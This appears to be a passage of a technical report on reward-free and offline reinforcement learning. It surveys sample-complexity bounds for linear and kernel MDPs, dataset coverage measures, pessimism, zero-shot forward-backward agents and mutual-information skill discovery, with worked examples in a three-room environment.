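In deterministic environments like this one, an agent that knows the reward while it explores needs only polynomially many episodes. The same holds for a reward-free agent with a simulator that can start in any state, because it can try both actions in the special state. Wang and colleagues left open whether ordinary reinforcement learning also becomes exponentially hard once randomness is allowed. *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* (2020) gives an exponential lower bound for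 planning, which also applies to learning because learning is no easier than planning.

The linear MDP assumption makes regression valid for every value function, including those of the exploration reward. In the tree, the exploration values need not be linear in the given features, so a regression on a few branches may be useless on the rest. The assumption also avoids this problem by excluding the tree. Lee and Oh (2024), in *Demystifying Linear MDPs and Novel Dynamics Aggregation Framework*, prove that a linear MDP needs at least about S/U features, where U is the largest number of states that a single action can lead to. This is because one can pick at least S/U state-action pairs in sequence, each leading to some state that none of the earlier pairs can reach, so no pair's transition probabilities are a weighted sum of the earlier ones. In the tree U is 1, so a linear MDP would need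 at least 2^(H−3) features at one of the steps, and a bound of d³H⁶/ε² would also be exponential in H.

This limits what "independent of the number of states" is worth. An agent that can move to a neighboring cell of a grid or stay put needs at least S/5 features, and S features if its moves are deterministic. If the state space is continuous and each action has finitely many possible outcomes, d is infinite. Lee and Oh reach similar conclusions for first-person navigation, robot control and board games. An exact linear model can stay small only if the outcomes of some actions spread over a sizable share of all states, and a precise robot does the opposite. (Approximate models can be smaller, at a price that a later section takes up.)

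### Does hiding the reward still cost extra?

In the tabular case, covering every reward multiplies the number of episodes by S. Wagenmaker, Chen and colleagues (2022) show in *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* that in linear MDPs it adds no factor of the feature dimension d. Their reward-free algorithm needs d²H⁵/ε² episodes when ε is small, and they prove that at least d²H²/ε² are necessary even if the agent knows the reward from the start.

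Their agent groups feature directions by how hard they are to reach. If no policy reaches a group with probability above about 2⁻ⁱ, errors there rarely affect the return. The agent can therefore tolerate 2ⁱ times as much uncertainty in that group, which takes 4ⁱ times fewer samples. Each sample takes about 2ⁱ times as many episodes to collect, so the harder groups still need fewer episodes overall. The agent also explores each step of the episode separately, which makes the value estimates for the next step independent of the data they are fitted to. This removes the extra factor of d in Wang and colleagues' bound.

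The lower bound comes from a one-step problem where the action can be any unit vector φ in d dimensions. The chance of success is 1/2 + θ·φ, where every coordinate of θ has the same small size Δ and an unknown sign. The best action raises the chance of success by Δ√d, so an agent must learn the signs to be near-optimal once Δ is about ε/√d. Each try yields only about Δ², or ε²/d, of information about all the signs combined, so getting most of the d signs right takes about d²/ε² tries.

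Learning a good policy for a single reward takes relatively few samples in the tabular case because the agent compares only a few actions in each state. A linear environment can have far more actions than features, and finding the best action for one reward may already require learning every direction in feature space accurately. In that case, knowing the reward before exploring does not reduce the number of samples needed.

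This comparison is between the hardest linear environments of a given dimension. A tabular environment is also a linear MDP, with d = SA, and hiding the reward there still increases the data needed by a factor of S. The upper and lower bounds for linear MDPs also differ by a factor of H³, and Wagenmaker and colleagues expect that both can be improved. At the size used above, d²H⁵/ε² is 10⁹, but their upper bound has a second term, d^(9/2)H⁶/ε, which is about 3 × 10¹¹. Wang and colleagues' bound is about 10¹¹ at that size. Ignoring constants, Wagenmaker and colleagues' total is lower only when ε is less than about 0.03.

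Two extensions make the result more practical. The planner can handle rewards that are not linear in the features, provided it can look up the reward of any state and action. The agent also doesn't need to revise its exploration after every episode. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) describes a method that achieves a sample complexity of d²H⁵/ε² with only H batches of data collection.

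### Beyond known linear features

*On the Statistical Efficiency of Reward-Free Exploration in Non-Linear RL* (Chen, Modi and colleagues, 2022) allows any class of functions that meets three conditions. The class need not be built on a fixed list of features, so it can consist of neural networks if they meet the conditions. First, the class must contain the optimal Q-values for every reward of interest, once the immediate reward is subtracted (realizability). Second, it must contain, roughly, the backup of every function in it (completeness). A function's backup is the value it implies one step earlier, which is the immediate reward plus the expected value of the best next action. Third, the class must have a low Bellman eluder dimension, which is the length of the longest sequence of situations in which each can reveal a prediction error that the earlier ones did not.

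The agent explores under a reward of zero, so the true return of every policy is zero. It takes differences between functions in the class, picks the one that predicts the highest return, and follows the policy derived from it. If the predicted return is well above zero, the function must be wrong at some step. The agent finds such a step, collects data there, discards every function with a large average error on those data, and repeats until no remaining function predicts a return much above zero. When the real reward arrives, the planner tests all candidate value functions against the saved datasets and uses the remaining one that predicts the highest return. A badly wrong candidate fails this test because it has the same errors as some function discarded during exploration, so the dataset that ruled out that function also rules out the candidate.

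Earlier results for low-rank MDPs assumed reachability, meaning that some policy visits every direction of the feature space with at least a fixed probability η. Their bounds grow without limit as η shrinks. Chen and colleagues don't need this assumption, because their agent only has to rule out wrong functions, not visit every direction. Their bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate feature maps, so a million candidates add a factor of about 14. But this result depends on the low-rank structure. If the true features guarantee only that backups of linear functions are linear, and the agent has to find those features in a list, it may need a number of episodes that is exponential in H or polynomial in the length of the list. This is true even if the agent knows the reward or has a simulator.

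The completeness assumption may be just as hard to drop. Chen and colleagues construct a case in which their algorithm fails without it, and they conjecture that no reward-free method can succeed with realizability alone, although realizability is enough for some methods that know the reward.

In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity in Reward-Free Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Kayal, Vakili and colleagues extend the theory to kernels, which measure the similarity of state-action pairs and amount to an infinite list of features of decreasing importance. For the Matérn family, a standard choice, they prove a bound of H(H³/ε)^(2+D/ν) episodes, where ν is the kernel's smoothness and D is the number of state and action dimensions combined. The bound's dependence on ε is the best possible. With ν = 2.5, halving ε multiplies the bound by 7 when D = 2 and by about 1,000 when D = 20, so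 a robot with many joints would need an extremely smooth environment for the bound to be practical. In simulations with one-dimensional states and actions, their method had lower regret than an earlier kernel method for all three kernels they tried. But they generated the transitions and rewards from the same kind of kernel, so the experiments don't show what happens when that assumption fails.

| Assumption | Source | Episodes |
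|---|---|---|
| Linear MDP, known features | Wang and colleagues | d³H⁶/ε² |
| Linear MDP, known features | Wagenmaker and colleagues | d²H⁵/ε² for small ε |
| Low-rank MDP, M candidate feature maps | Chen and colleagues | d³H⁸A log M/ε², plus a term for the size of the reward class |
| Matérn kernel and a form of completeness | Kayal and colleagues | H(H³/ε)^(2+D/ν) |
| Only the optimal Q-values linear | Wang and colleagues | At least of order 2^H |

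Chen and colleagues bound the number of episodes, but their algorithm is not computationally efficient. In *Online Sub-Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, Kong, Salakhutdinov and colleagues (2023) reduce how often an agent must recompute its policy, from about once per episode to a number of times that grows only logarithmically with the number of episodes. They also apply the technique to reward-free learning. Each recomputation may still be intractable, and *Breaking the Computational Barrier* (May 2026) still describes algorithms for general function classes as typically intractable. As an alternative, *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets a weaker goal, in which the agent has to match only the best policy in a given class, and makes assumptions about that class instead of the environment.

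### What a practitioner can check

Without any data, an engineer can confirm that rewards stay between 0 and 1, that they are linear in the features or available for every state and action, and that the budget of episodes is large enough for the chosen d. The engineer can also roughly estimate the number of states, S, and the number of outcomes per action, U. If d is smaller than S/U, the environment is not exactly a linear MDP. Choosing features without prior knowledge is risky. *Online Sparse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) warns that such features can require as many dimensions as there are episodes, which makes it impossible to collect d² episodes.

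Data can refute linearity but not confirm it. To test it, the engineer chooses a function of the next state, such as whether a gripper is closed, fits it to the features on half of the transitions, and looks for a pattern in the errors on the other half. A clear pattern means that the features are wrong. The absence of a pattern supports linearity only for that function and only where there are data, but the theorem requires it for every function and every state-action pair. More tests on the same data can't close this gap, because two environments that differ only in a place the agent never visited produce identical datasets.

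Completeness is even harder to test because it concerns every function in the class, not just the one the agent ends up using. The squared error of a prediction also combines error from poor fit with the randomness of the transitions. Separating the two generally requires sampling several transitions from the same state, which is rarely possible when the agent observes camera images. A larger network does not solve the problem, because although it is more likely to contain the optimal Q-values, the class must also contain the backup of every function it adds.

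The agent can compute its remaining uncertainty, and in Wang and colleagues' method an engineer could use this to decide when to stop exploring. But the calculation assumes the features are correct. In the three-room example, the computed uncertainty about action 4 falls to 1.08/√n even though the agent never tries it, and it would fall just as far if action 4 led somewhere other than the features imply.

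## Checking whether an existing dataset can serve many rewards

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent cannot explore and has to learn from data recorded for another purpose. *Optimal Uniform OPE and Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Yin and Wang, 2021) gives medicine as an example, because hospitals have plenty of records but can't safely try unproven treatments. The exploration guarantees above don't apply to such a dataset, since nobody collected it with every reward in mind. Whether it can serve many rewards depends on how well it covers the policies that future rewards will call for.

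### Comparing a policy with the data

Let μₕ(s, a) be the share of recorded episodes in which the collector took action a in state s at step h. For a policy with occupancy ρₕ, the concentrability coefficient is the largest ratio

C = max ρₕ(s, a) / μₕ(s, a)

over all states, actions and steps. For a set of policies, it is the largest ratio that any of them produces. A coefficient of 1 means that the data match the policy exactly. The coefficient is infinite if the policy does something that never occurs in the data. (Jin and colleagues' exploration method keeps it at or below 2SAH for significant states.)

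As in the exploration proof above, the coefficient C limits how much larger a model's squared error can be where the policy goes than on the data. It also implies that anything the policy does in every episode occurs, on average, at least N/C times in N recorded episodes.

Suppose two collectors each recorded 1,000 episodes in the three-room example. The first took action 4 in 1% of episodes and each of the other three actions in 33%. The second took all four actions equally often. With n samples of action 4, its estimated 0.4 chance of reaching C has a standard error of √(0.4 × 0.6/n).

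| | Action 4 in 1% of episodes | Equal use |
|---|---|---|
| Samples of action 4 | 10 | 250 |
| Ratio for the policy that always takes action 4 | 100 | 4 |
| Standard error of its chance of reaching C | 0.155 | 0.031 |
| Chance that action 4 looks better than action 3 for reaching C | 26% | 1% |

The last row matters when the reward is 1 in C and 0 elsewhere. Action 3 is then best, with a return of 0.5 against 0.4, but about a quarter of the datasets from the first collector would make action 4 look better.

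A ratio of 100 can overstate the problem if the agent can generalize between actions. With the linear features from the previous section, action 4's chance of reaching C is 0.8 times that of action 3, because actions 1 and 2 never lead there. The 330 samples of action 3 then give a standard error of 0.022, lower than 250 direct samples of action 4 would give. *What can online reinforcement learning with function approximation benefit from general coverage* (2023) therefore lists conditions on feature coverage alongside concentrability, though the feature conditions are only as reliable as the features themselves.

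### One reward or every reward

The first collector's data are adequate for some rewards. If only A gives reward, the best policy takes action 1, which has 330 samples and a ratio of about 3. But if B gives a reward of 0.5 and C gives 1, the best policy takes action 4, which has a ratio of 100. Single-policy coverage, where the data cover one good policy for a given reward, is therefore enough for an agent with one known reward.

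An agent that must be ready for any reward needs all-policy coverage, because each vertex of the achievable set is the best policy for some reward. If the collector had never taken action 4, the data would look the same whether action 4 always led to C or never did. With a reward of 1 in C, picking action 3 loses 0.5 in the first case, and picking action 4 loses 0.5 in the second.

Covering the vertices is also enough because, for a given state, action and step, the ratio is linear in ρ and so reaches its maximum at a vertex. An engineer who knows the transition probabilities can find that maximum without listing the vertices. Planning with indicator rewards, as in Jin and colleagues' method, gives the highest probability of reaching each state-action pair at each step. The all-policy coefficient is the largest ratio of these probabilities to the corresponding values of μ.

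Yin and Wang work out how many recorded episodes are enough when the transition probabilities are the same at every step and the collector visits every reachable state. Let d be the rarest state-action pair's share of all recorded steps. Ignoring constants and logarithms of the other quantities, H² log K/(dε²) episodes are enough for K rewards fixed in advance, and H²S/(dε²) are enough for every reward. With ten states, four actions, H = 10 and ε = 0.1, evenly spread data (d = 1/40) give 4 million episodes for every reward, the same as for deliberate exploration when the transition probabilities don't change between steps. If the rarest pair makes up a thousandth of the steps, the figure rises to 100 million.

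This measure is stricter than concentrability. If no policy can reach some state often, d is small, even if the collector reached that state as often as any policy could. In return, Yin and Wang's bound holds from every starting state, unlike the earlier exploration guarantees.

### The best coverage any dataset could have

A high coefficient may come from poor data collection or from the environment itself. To separate these causes, Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*, define coverability as the lowest all-policy coefficient that any data distribution could achieve, even one designed by someone who knows the environment. At each step, every state-action pair has a highest probability with which any policy can reach it. The paper proves that coverability equals the sum of these probabilities over all pairs, at the step where that sum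 is largest.

The proof is short. If the data are distributed in proportion to the highest probabilities, no ratio exceeds the sum of those probabilities. Conversely, if a data distribution μ has coefficient C, each pair's highest probability is at most C times its probability under μ. Summing over all pairs shows that the highest probabilities add up to at most C.

In the hub of the three-room example, a policy can take any one of the four actions with certainty, so the sum is 4. For the rooms, counting each once, the sum is 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5. Coverability is therefore 4. The collector who used all actions equally achieved a coefficient of 4, so the first collector's coefficient of 100 was avoidable.

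In other environments, no dataset of reasonable size would be enough. At the bottom of the binary tree from the previous section, a policy can reach any of the 2^(H−2) state-action pairs with certainty. Coverability is therefore at least 2^(H−2), or about 3 × 10¹⁴ for H = 50.

Large observations alone do not raise coverability. If camera images show a small set of underlying states, and the agent can tell which state each image shows, coverability is at most the number of underlying states times the number of actions. Xie and colleagues prove that this remains true when the images also contain changing backgrounds that the agent can't influence. A robot's data can therefore have good coverage even if hardly any image occurs twice, and counting images would not reveal it.

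Xie and colleagues also show that, under the completeness assumption from the previous section, low coverability lets an agent explore efficiently without knowing the ideal data distribution. The existence of a distribution that covers only the best policy isn't enough for efficient exploration.

*Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* describes a stricter measure, pushforward concentrability, which is at least as large as concentrability and can be arbitrarily larger. A dataset whose pushforward concentrability is too high may therefore still be good enough. No dataset can have a concentrability coefficient below coverability. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this relation as a well-known duality.

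### What pessimism can repair

Single-policy coverage is enough only if the agent isn't misled by actions that are rare in the data. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a single decision. The best action always gives a reward of 0.5 and makes up most of the data. The other actions give a reward of 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, and they appear rarely. If one of them appears once and happens to give 1, its average reward in the data is 1, so a planner that picks the action with the highest average will choose it.

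Like Ridel and Cohen's planner, their method subtracts a penalty where data are sparse. With A actions, n samples of the action and an allowed failure probability δ, the penalty is

√(log(2A/δ) / (2n)).

The agent then chooses the action with the highest remaining score. When the agent makes only one choice, its expected shortfall against any fixed action is of order √(C/N), where C is the coefficient of that action alone. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove a similar bound against the optimal policy for sequences of actions.

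In the first collector's three-room data, with δ = 0.001, the penalty is 0.67 for action 4 and 0.12 for the others. If only C has a reward of 1, action 3 scores about 0.38. Action 4 could score at most 0.33, even if all ten samples had landed in C, so the 26% chance of a mistake falls to almost zero.

But for the reward of 0.5 in B and 1 in C, action 4 is the best choice. Its expected score is 0.7 − 0.67 = 0.03, while actions 2 and 3 score about 0.38, so the pessimistic agent picks one of those and gets a return 0.2 lower than action 4's. The agent would need about 45 samples of action 4 to start choosing it. With the second collector's data, action 4 scores 0.57 and the agent chooses it.

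Pessimism can keep an agent from trusting a lucky sample, but it adds no information about where rarely or never tried actions lead. When the reward is chosen without looking at the data, a pessimistic agent does about as well as the best policy the data cover, which may be far worse than the best policy for that reward.

### Better data or a better algorithm?

Before 2022, most benchmark datasets for offline learning came from agents practising the same task later used for testing. *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data* (Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2022) introduced ExORL, a project that instead collected data without any reward. Nine collectors gathered data in simulated environments from the DeepMind control suite. One acted at random, and the others sought out prediction errors, unfamiliar states or distinguishable skills. Each normally recorded a million transitions.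 The researchers then computed a chosen task's reward for every transition and trained five algorithms on the labelled data.

Three of the algorithms (TD3+BC, CRR and CQL) have safeguards against actions missing from the data. A fourth, behavior cloning, copies recorded actions. The fifth, TD3, a standard algorithm with no such safeguard, usually did best on the exploratory data. Yarats and colleagues suggest that diverse data leave fewer gaps where value estimates can go wrong.

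They also compared exploratory data for a simulated two-legged walker with data from an agent learning to stand. TD3 scored 106% higher on average with the exploratory data across standing, walking, running and flipping. This comparison somewhat favors exploratory data, because TD3 lacks the safeguards needed for narrow data, and TD3+BC was the strongest algorithm on task-specific data. Still, the task-specific data did not transfer well to other tasks with any algorithm tested.

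A dataset that is only partly exploratory can still serve many rewards. When dataset size was fixed at a million transitions, TD3 trained on a mixture with 25% exploratory data did nearly as well on new tasks as TD3 trained on exploratory data alone. Someone with a large archive of data from routine operation may therefore gain more from adding some deliberate exploration than from using a more elaborate algorithm.

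More exploration did not always help. On a reaching task with a simulated robot arm, the random collector beat all the others, which had spent too much time moving the arm outside its workspace. On a running task for a different body, none of the datasets produced near-optimal performance. When Yarats and colleagues increased the walker data to ten million transitions, gains on the running task began to level off before the agent reached the best possible score. These tests also cover only a few tasks that people consider natural, a small fraction of all possible rewards.

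### Zero-shot agents on poor data

An agent that must immediately produce a policy for a new reward can't train a separate offline learner for it. Forward-backward (FB) agents, whose training is explained in a later section, instead learn approximate successor measures for a family of policies. They have the same problem with rare actions. During training, the agent estimates which states it will visit by assuming that it takes the action it currently rates highest in the next state. If the data don't include that action in that state, nothing corrects an overestimate, and the error spreads to earlier states.

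Jeen, Bewley and Cullen (2023), in *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data*, found that as datasets got smaller and less diverse, predicted values rose while actual returns were low. They added a penalty that lowers the agent's predictions for actions it rates highly and raises them for actions in the dataset, across many task vectors instead of one task. The penalty has two versions, one that adjusts predicted values and one that adjusts predicted state visits.

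One experiment tested what adjusting the values can repair by removing every leftward action from a maze dataset. The remaining data still contained enough information to reach two goals. The plain FB agent overestimated the value of the missing actions and reached neither goal, while the agent with adjusted values reached both.

The comparison covered 17 tasks in four simulated environments and used data from RND (a collector that seeks unfamiliar states), DIAYN (a collector that learns distinguishable skills) and random actions. The scores below are interquartile means, which average the middle half of the results.

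| Data | Plain FB | Adjusted values | Adjusted visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| RND, full dataset | 389 | 390 | 396 |
| DIAYN, full dataset | 269 | 280 | 283 |
| Random, full dataset | 111 | 131 | 133 |
| All three, full datasets | 256 | 267 | 271 |
| All three, cut to 100,000 transitions each | 99 | 148 | 136 |

On the full datasets, switching from random data to RND data raised the plain FB agent's score by 278 points, while neither penalty added more than 22 on any dataset. The penalties helped much more when data were scarce, raising the overall score by about half in the better case. But on the small random dataset all the FB versions did similarly badly, presumably because it contained too little to learn from. Narrow datasets from agents practising a single task were also difficult. On these, the plain FB agent reached only 10% of the score of CQL, which was given the task, and the version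 with adjusted values reached about two-thirds.

Later work suggests that such penalties don't fully correct the predictions either. A successor measure counts expected visits, so it can't be negative. *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Zheng, Teyssier and colleagues, 2025) found many negative values and some enormous ones in FB agents trained on RND data. Adjusting predicted visits reduced the problem but didn't remove it, and making the original networks larger didn't improve performance.

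Their own method, BREEZE, estimates the value of the next state from recorded actions only. It then chooses actions with probability proportional to

μ(a | s) exp(α × advantage),

where μ(a | s) is the collector's probability of taking action a in state s, the advantage is how much better than the state's estimated value the action appears to be, and α sets how strongly the agent favors it. Zheng and colleagues report the best or nearly the best performance on two benchmarks, including with small datasets. But the formula gives an action probability zero if the collector never took it, so in the maze or the hub the agent still can't discover a better action that is absent from the data.

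### Collecting what is missing

If the agent can still act in the environment, it can collect the missing data itself. An obvious way is to run the policies for random task vectors and train on the resulting data. Hu, Armengol Urpí and colleagues tried this with a simulated four-legged robot in *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and found that the diversity of the data stagnated. The robot rarely moved fast, so the agent had little data for learning fast movement.

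In FB-MEBE, the agent estimates how densely its past data cover different states. For 80% of its exploration, it sets itself goals that favor the sparsely covered states, and for the rest it uses random task vectors. A separate penalty discourages unnatural movements such as dragging the feet. The method had the best average score on tasks that require a given velocity and matched the best alternative on tasks that require a given body orientation. The policies also worked on a real robot without further training.

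Density estimates become less accurate with many dimensions, so Hu and colleagues had to choose which quantities to cover. They measured density only over horizontal velocity for the velocity tasks, and only over the direction of gravity relative to the body for the orientation tasks. The test rewards concerned those same quantities. The experiments therefore show better preparation for the kinds of rewards the researchers had in mind, but they provide little evidence about others, such as a reward for where the robot puts its feet. FB-MEBE's focus on rare states also made it do worse than simpler methods on orientation tasks with small angles, which random exploration already covers well.

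### Giving old data new rewards

A reward-free dataset becomes ordinary training data once every transition has a reward. If the reward is a known function of the recorded states and actions, as in ExORL, a program can calculate it exactly for each transition. Relabeling doesn't change the transitions themselves, so it adds no coverage.

Adding data from other tasks can make a policy worse, even when the data are correctly relabeled with the new reward. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Data Sharing for Multi-Task Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated walker to jump from 5,000 expert transitions and got an average return of 1,575. When they added about 141,000 relabeled transitions from running forward and backward, the return fell to 885. The learner, CQL, keeps its policy close to the behavior in the data, and most of that behavior was now poor jumping. In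 another experiment, where all the data were of medium quality, sharing raised the average return over three tasks from 285 to 748. They propose sharing a transition only if a cautious estimate of its value for the new task is higher than the average for that task's own data.

Often, though, people have to supply the reward labels and can label only some of the data. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data Sharing through Kernel Function Approximation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes fitting a reward function to the labeled part and using it to label the rest, so errors in that function carry over to the new labels. *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) studies the cruder method of giving every unlabeled transition the lowest possible reward, zero.

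This doesn't change the ranking of policies if the labeled share is the same everywhere. Suppose B gives a reward of 0.5 and C gives 1, and 40% of the visits to each room have labels. The average labels are then 0.2 and 0.4, and action 4 is still best. But if all visits to B have labels and only 40% of those to C do, the averages are 0.5 and 0.4. Action 4 then appears to return 0.46 and action 2 0.5, so the agent chooses action 2 and loses 0.2 of true return.

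Adding the unlabeled data can help despite this bias. Yu and colleagues prove a bound in which the sampling error grows with the square of the task's effective length, while the bias grows in proportion to it. Large amounts of unlabeled data can therefore help most in long tasks with few labels. If there isn't much more unlabeled than labeled data, the bias may outweigh the reduction in sampling error.

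Relabeling each episode with the goal it happened to reach introduces a different bias. Suppose a collector took action 4 in 500 episodes and action 3 in 100. About 200 of the action 4 episodes would reach C, compared with about 50 of the action 3 episodes. An agent that copies the most common successful action would choose action 4, although action 3 succeeds more often per attempt. Keeping the failed attempts in the data avoids this mistake.

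### Checks and their blind spots

Jeen and colleagues note that no unambiguous measure of dataset quality exists. They ranked their own datasets by how well TD3 did with each in the maze, and acknowledge that this is imperfect. Checks that use only recorded data also cannot detect outcomes missing from that data. If action 4 led to an unknown fourth room 1% of the time, ten samples of that action would miss the room in about 90% of datasets.

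| Check | Warning sign | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Count the samples of each state-action pair | Some pairs have very few | Misses states that nobody visited, and fails for images that never repeat |
| Use a model to find the highest probability of reaching each pair, and divide by its share of the data | A large ratio | A model learned from the same data lacks routes that the collector never took |
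| Find the feature direction with the least data | Hardly any data in that direction | Wrong features can hide a gap |
| Measure how evenly the data cover chosen quantities, such as velocity | Most data fall in a small region | Ignores every other quantity, and gives credit for useless states |
| Train offline agents on several sample rewards and test them | Low returns | Covers only those rewards, and can't separate bad data from a bad algorithm |
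| Look for impossible predictions, such as negative visits or values above the maximum | Any such prediction | A possible value can still be wrong |
| Compare calculated rewards with trusted labels | They disagree | Tests only the situations that have trusted labels |

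## Skills that maximize mutual information: a starting point, not a full set of solutions

An agent without a reward can also train skills, in the hope that one of them will suit the later reward or be easy to adapt to it. *Diversity is All You Need* (2018) introduced DIAYN, one of the data collectors in the previous section. In each episode, DIAYN runs a randomly chosen skill. A second network, the discriminator, predicts from the visited states which skill is running, and the agent's pretraining reward rises with the probability the discriminator assigns to the correct skill. DIAYN also trains each skill to act as randomly as it can while staying recognizable, which pushes the skills toward different states.

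Eysenbach and colleagues proved that skills that maximize mutual information generally miss some optimal policies, but that the average of these skills is the initialization with the lowest worst-case cost. Both results assume that the method maximizes mutual information perfectly.

### Skills lie as far as possible from their average

Let p(z) be the probability of running skill z, ρ_z the skill's occupancy measure, and m the average of these occupancies, weighted by p(z). The mutual information between skill and state is

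I = Σ p(z) KL(ρ_z ‖ m), where KL(ρ_z ‖ m) = Σ ρ_z(s) log(ρ_z(s) / m(s)).

The first sum runs over skills and the second over states. The KL divergence is zero if a skill visits every state exactly as often as the average does, and large if the skill often visits states that are rare in the average. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats.

Real algorithms train one network for all skills. Eysenbach and colleagues analyze a simpler model, in which every possible policy is a candidate and the algorithm only chooses the probabilities p(z). It sets nearly all of them to zero, and the policies with nonzero probability are the skills.

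If the algorithm moves a little probability to one policy, taking it proportionally from all the others, the mutual information I changes at a rate equal to that policy's divergence from the average m, minus I. The algorithm can therefore increase I by adding any policy whose divergence exceeds I or dropping any skill whose divergence is below I. At the maximum, all skills have the same divergence from m, and no other policy has a larger one. The skills are also vertices of the achievable set, because KL divergence is strictly convex and a mixture of two different policies is therefore always closer to m than the farther of the two.

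In the three-room example, the best probabilities for actions 1 to 4 are 1/3, 4/9, 2/9 and 0. The average then spends 4/9 of its time in A, 4/9 in B and 1/9 in C. (Counting the hub would multiply every divergence by 0.9 and change nothing else.)

| Action | Divergence from the average | Nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ln(9/4) | 0.811 |
| 2 | ln(9/4) | 0.811 |
| 3 | 0.5 ln(9/8) + 0.5 ln(9/2) = ln(9/4) | 0.811 |
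| 4 | 0.6 ln(1.35) + 0.4 ln(3.6) | 0.692 |

The agent never learns action 4 because it is too close to the average. Giving it a probability of 10% would lower the mutual information from 0.811 to 0.793. If the reward is 0.5 in B and 1 in C, the agent therefore earns 0.5 instead of 0.7.

Increasing the number of skills doesn't solve this. Practical algorithms often fix all skills at equal probability. With four equally likely skills, mutual information is highest (0.801) when two of them learn action 2, compared with 0.728 when all four learn different actions. *Task Adaptation from Skills* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives a three-state example in which the best four equally likely skills are two identical pairs.

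### At most one skill per state

Eysenbach and colleagues limit the number of distinct skills to |S| by counting unknowns and equations. The average m consists of |S| numbers that add up to one, so it has |S| − 1 degrees of freedom, and the common divergence adds one more unknown. Each skill contributes one equation, which sets its divergence from m equal to the common value. The equations from |S| skills determine all the unknowns, so another skill would satisfy its own equation only by coincidence. Eysenbach and colleagues assume that no such coincidence occurs, a condition they call non-concyclic vertices.

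An environment with 20 states and 4 actions can have about a trillion vertices, but perfect mutual-information learning would find at most 20 of them, and it may find fewer. Yang and colleagues describe an environment with three states and three vertices. The agent learns skills for the two vertices that are 0.253 nats from the average and ignores the third, which is only 0.105 nats away.

Yang and colleagues also drop the assumption about coincidences, so more than |S| vertices can have the same divergence from the average, and several different sets of skills may maximize the objective. Any vertex with a smaller divergence still gets no probability, however many skills the agent may learn.

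Eysenbach and colleagues considered a small change to the objective that lets skills also be recognizable by their actions, which raises the limit to |S| × |A| skills. But the additional skills may differ only in their actions and have the same state occupancies as existing skills. In one example with six vertices, the modified objective covered three, the same number as the original. The remaining task, which they named the vertex discovery problem, is to find the smallest set of policies that includes one at every vertex. In 2021 they knew of no practical algorithm that solves it exactly.

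### Why the average is a good starting point

If the skills are too few to search through, an agent can instead start from their average and adapt. To follow the average, it draws a skill according to p(z) and runs it. In symbols, the adaptation cost from the first section (remaining regret plus KL divergence), for an initial occupancy ρ and a reward r, is

cost(ρ, r) = min [ρ⁺·r − ρ\*·r + KL(ρ\* ‖ ρ)].

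Here ρ⁺ is the achievable occupancy with the highest return, and ρ\* is the one the agent adapts to, chosen to minimize the sum. The theorem is that m minimizes the worst-case cost, and that this minimum equals the maximum mutual information. The proof has three steps.

1. *Solve the adaptation.* Ignore for the moment that some policy must be able to produce ρ\*. Calculus then gives a ρ\*(s) proportional to ρ(s) exp(r(s)), so the agent shifts its time towards rewarding states. Substituting this into the cost leaves ρ⁺·r − log Σ ρ(s) exp(r(s)).
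2. *Find the worst reward.* For any achievable ρ⁺, the reward that makes this expression largest is r(s) = log(ρ⁺(s)/ρ(s)), plus any constant. The expression then equals KL(ρ⁺ ‖ ρ). An adversary picks the ρ⁺ for which this is largest, so the worst-case cost of starting at ρ is its largest divergence from any achievable occupancy.
3. *Choose the starting point.* With p(z) at its best values, the average of KL(ρ_z ‖ ρ) over the skills equals I + KL(m ‖ ρ) for every ρ. This is at least I, so from any starting point some skill is at least I away. From m, no policy is more than I away, so m is the best choice.

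The last step is a classic theorem about communication channels. If the skill is the message and the visited state is the received signal, the maximum mutual information is the channel's capacity. Maximizing mutual information pushes skills apart, which also moves their average closer to the policy farthest from that average.

The published proof never restores the requirement it drops in step 1, which matters for individual rewards. With a reward of 5 in B and 10 in C, the formula for ρ\* has an agent starting from m spend 97% of its time in C, but no policy can spend more than 50% of its time there.

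The theorem still holds, because restoring the requirement doesn't change the worst-case sum of regret and KL divergence for any starting point. This worst case can't fall, because the requirement takes options away from the agent. It can't rise either, because the agent can still adapt all the way to ρ⁺, which some policy produces. The agent then has no regret, and the sum is KL(ρ⁺ ‖ ρ), which is at most the largest divergence found in step 2.

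### What changes when rewards are bounded

The theorem lets the adversary use rewards of any size, and the proof makes full use of this. To make action 1 the costliest target, the adversary has to attach arbitrarily large penalties to B and C. The exploration guarantees earlier in this report assume rewards between 0 and 1. Under that limit, the average of the skills is no longer the best starting point in the three-room example:

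| Starting point | Time in A, B, C | Worst cost, any reward | Worst cost, rewards from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the mutual-information skills | 0.44, 0.44, 0.11 | 0.811 | 0.433 |
| Less time in C | 0.47, 0.47, 0.06 | 1.091 | 0.413 |
| All four actions equally often | 0.375, 0.4, 0.225 | 0.981 | 0.503 |
| Coin toss between actions 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | Infinite | 0.5 |

The coin toss has an infinite penalty in the third column because KL divergence is infinite whenever the agent moves to a state it never visited at the start. If rewards range from 0 to 1, the agent can instead avoid C and accept a regret of 0.5.

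The definition of cost also gives one nat of KL divergence the same weight as one unit of return. This weighting affects which starting point is best only when rewards are bounded, because with unlimited rewards the adversary can rescale the reward to compensate. In the example with bounded rewards, increasing the weight on KL divergence moves the best starting point towards the coin toss, which has the lowest worst-case regret without any adaptation. Decreasing the weight moves it towards the average of the skills.

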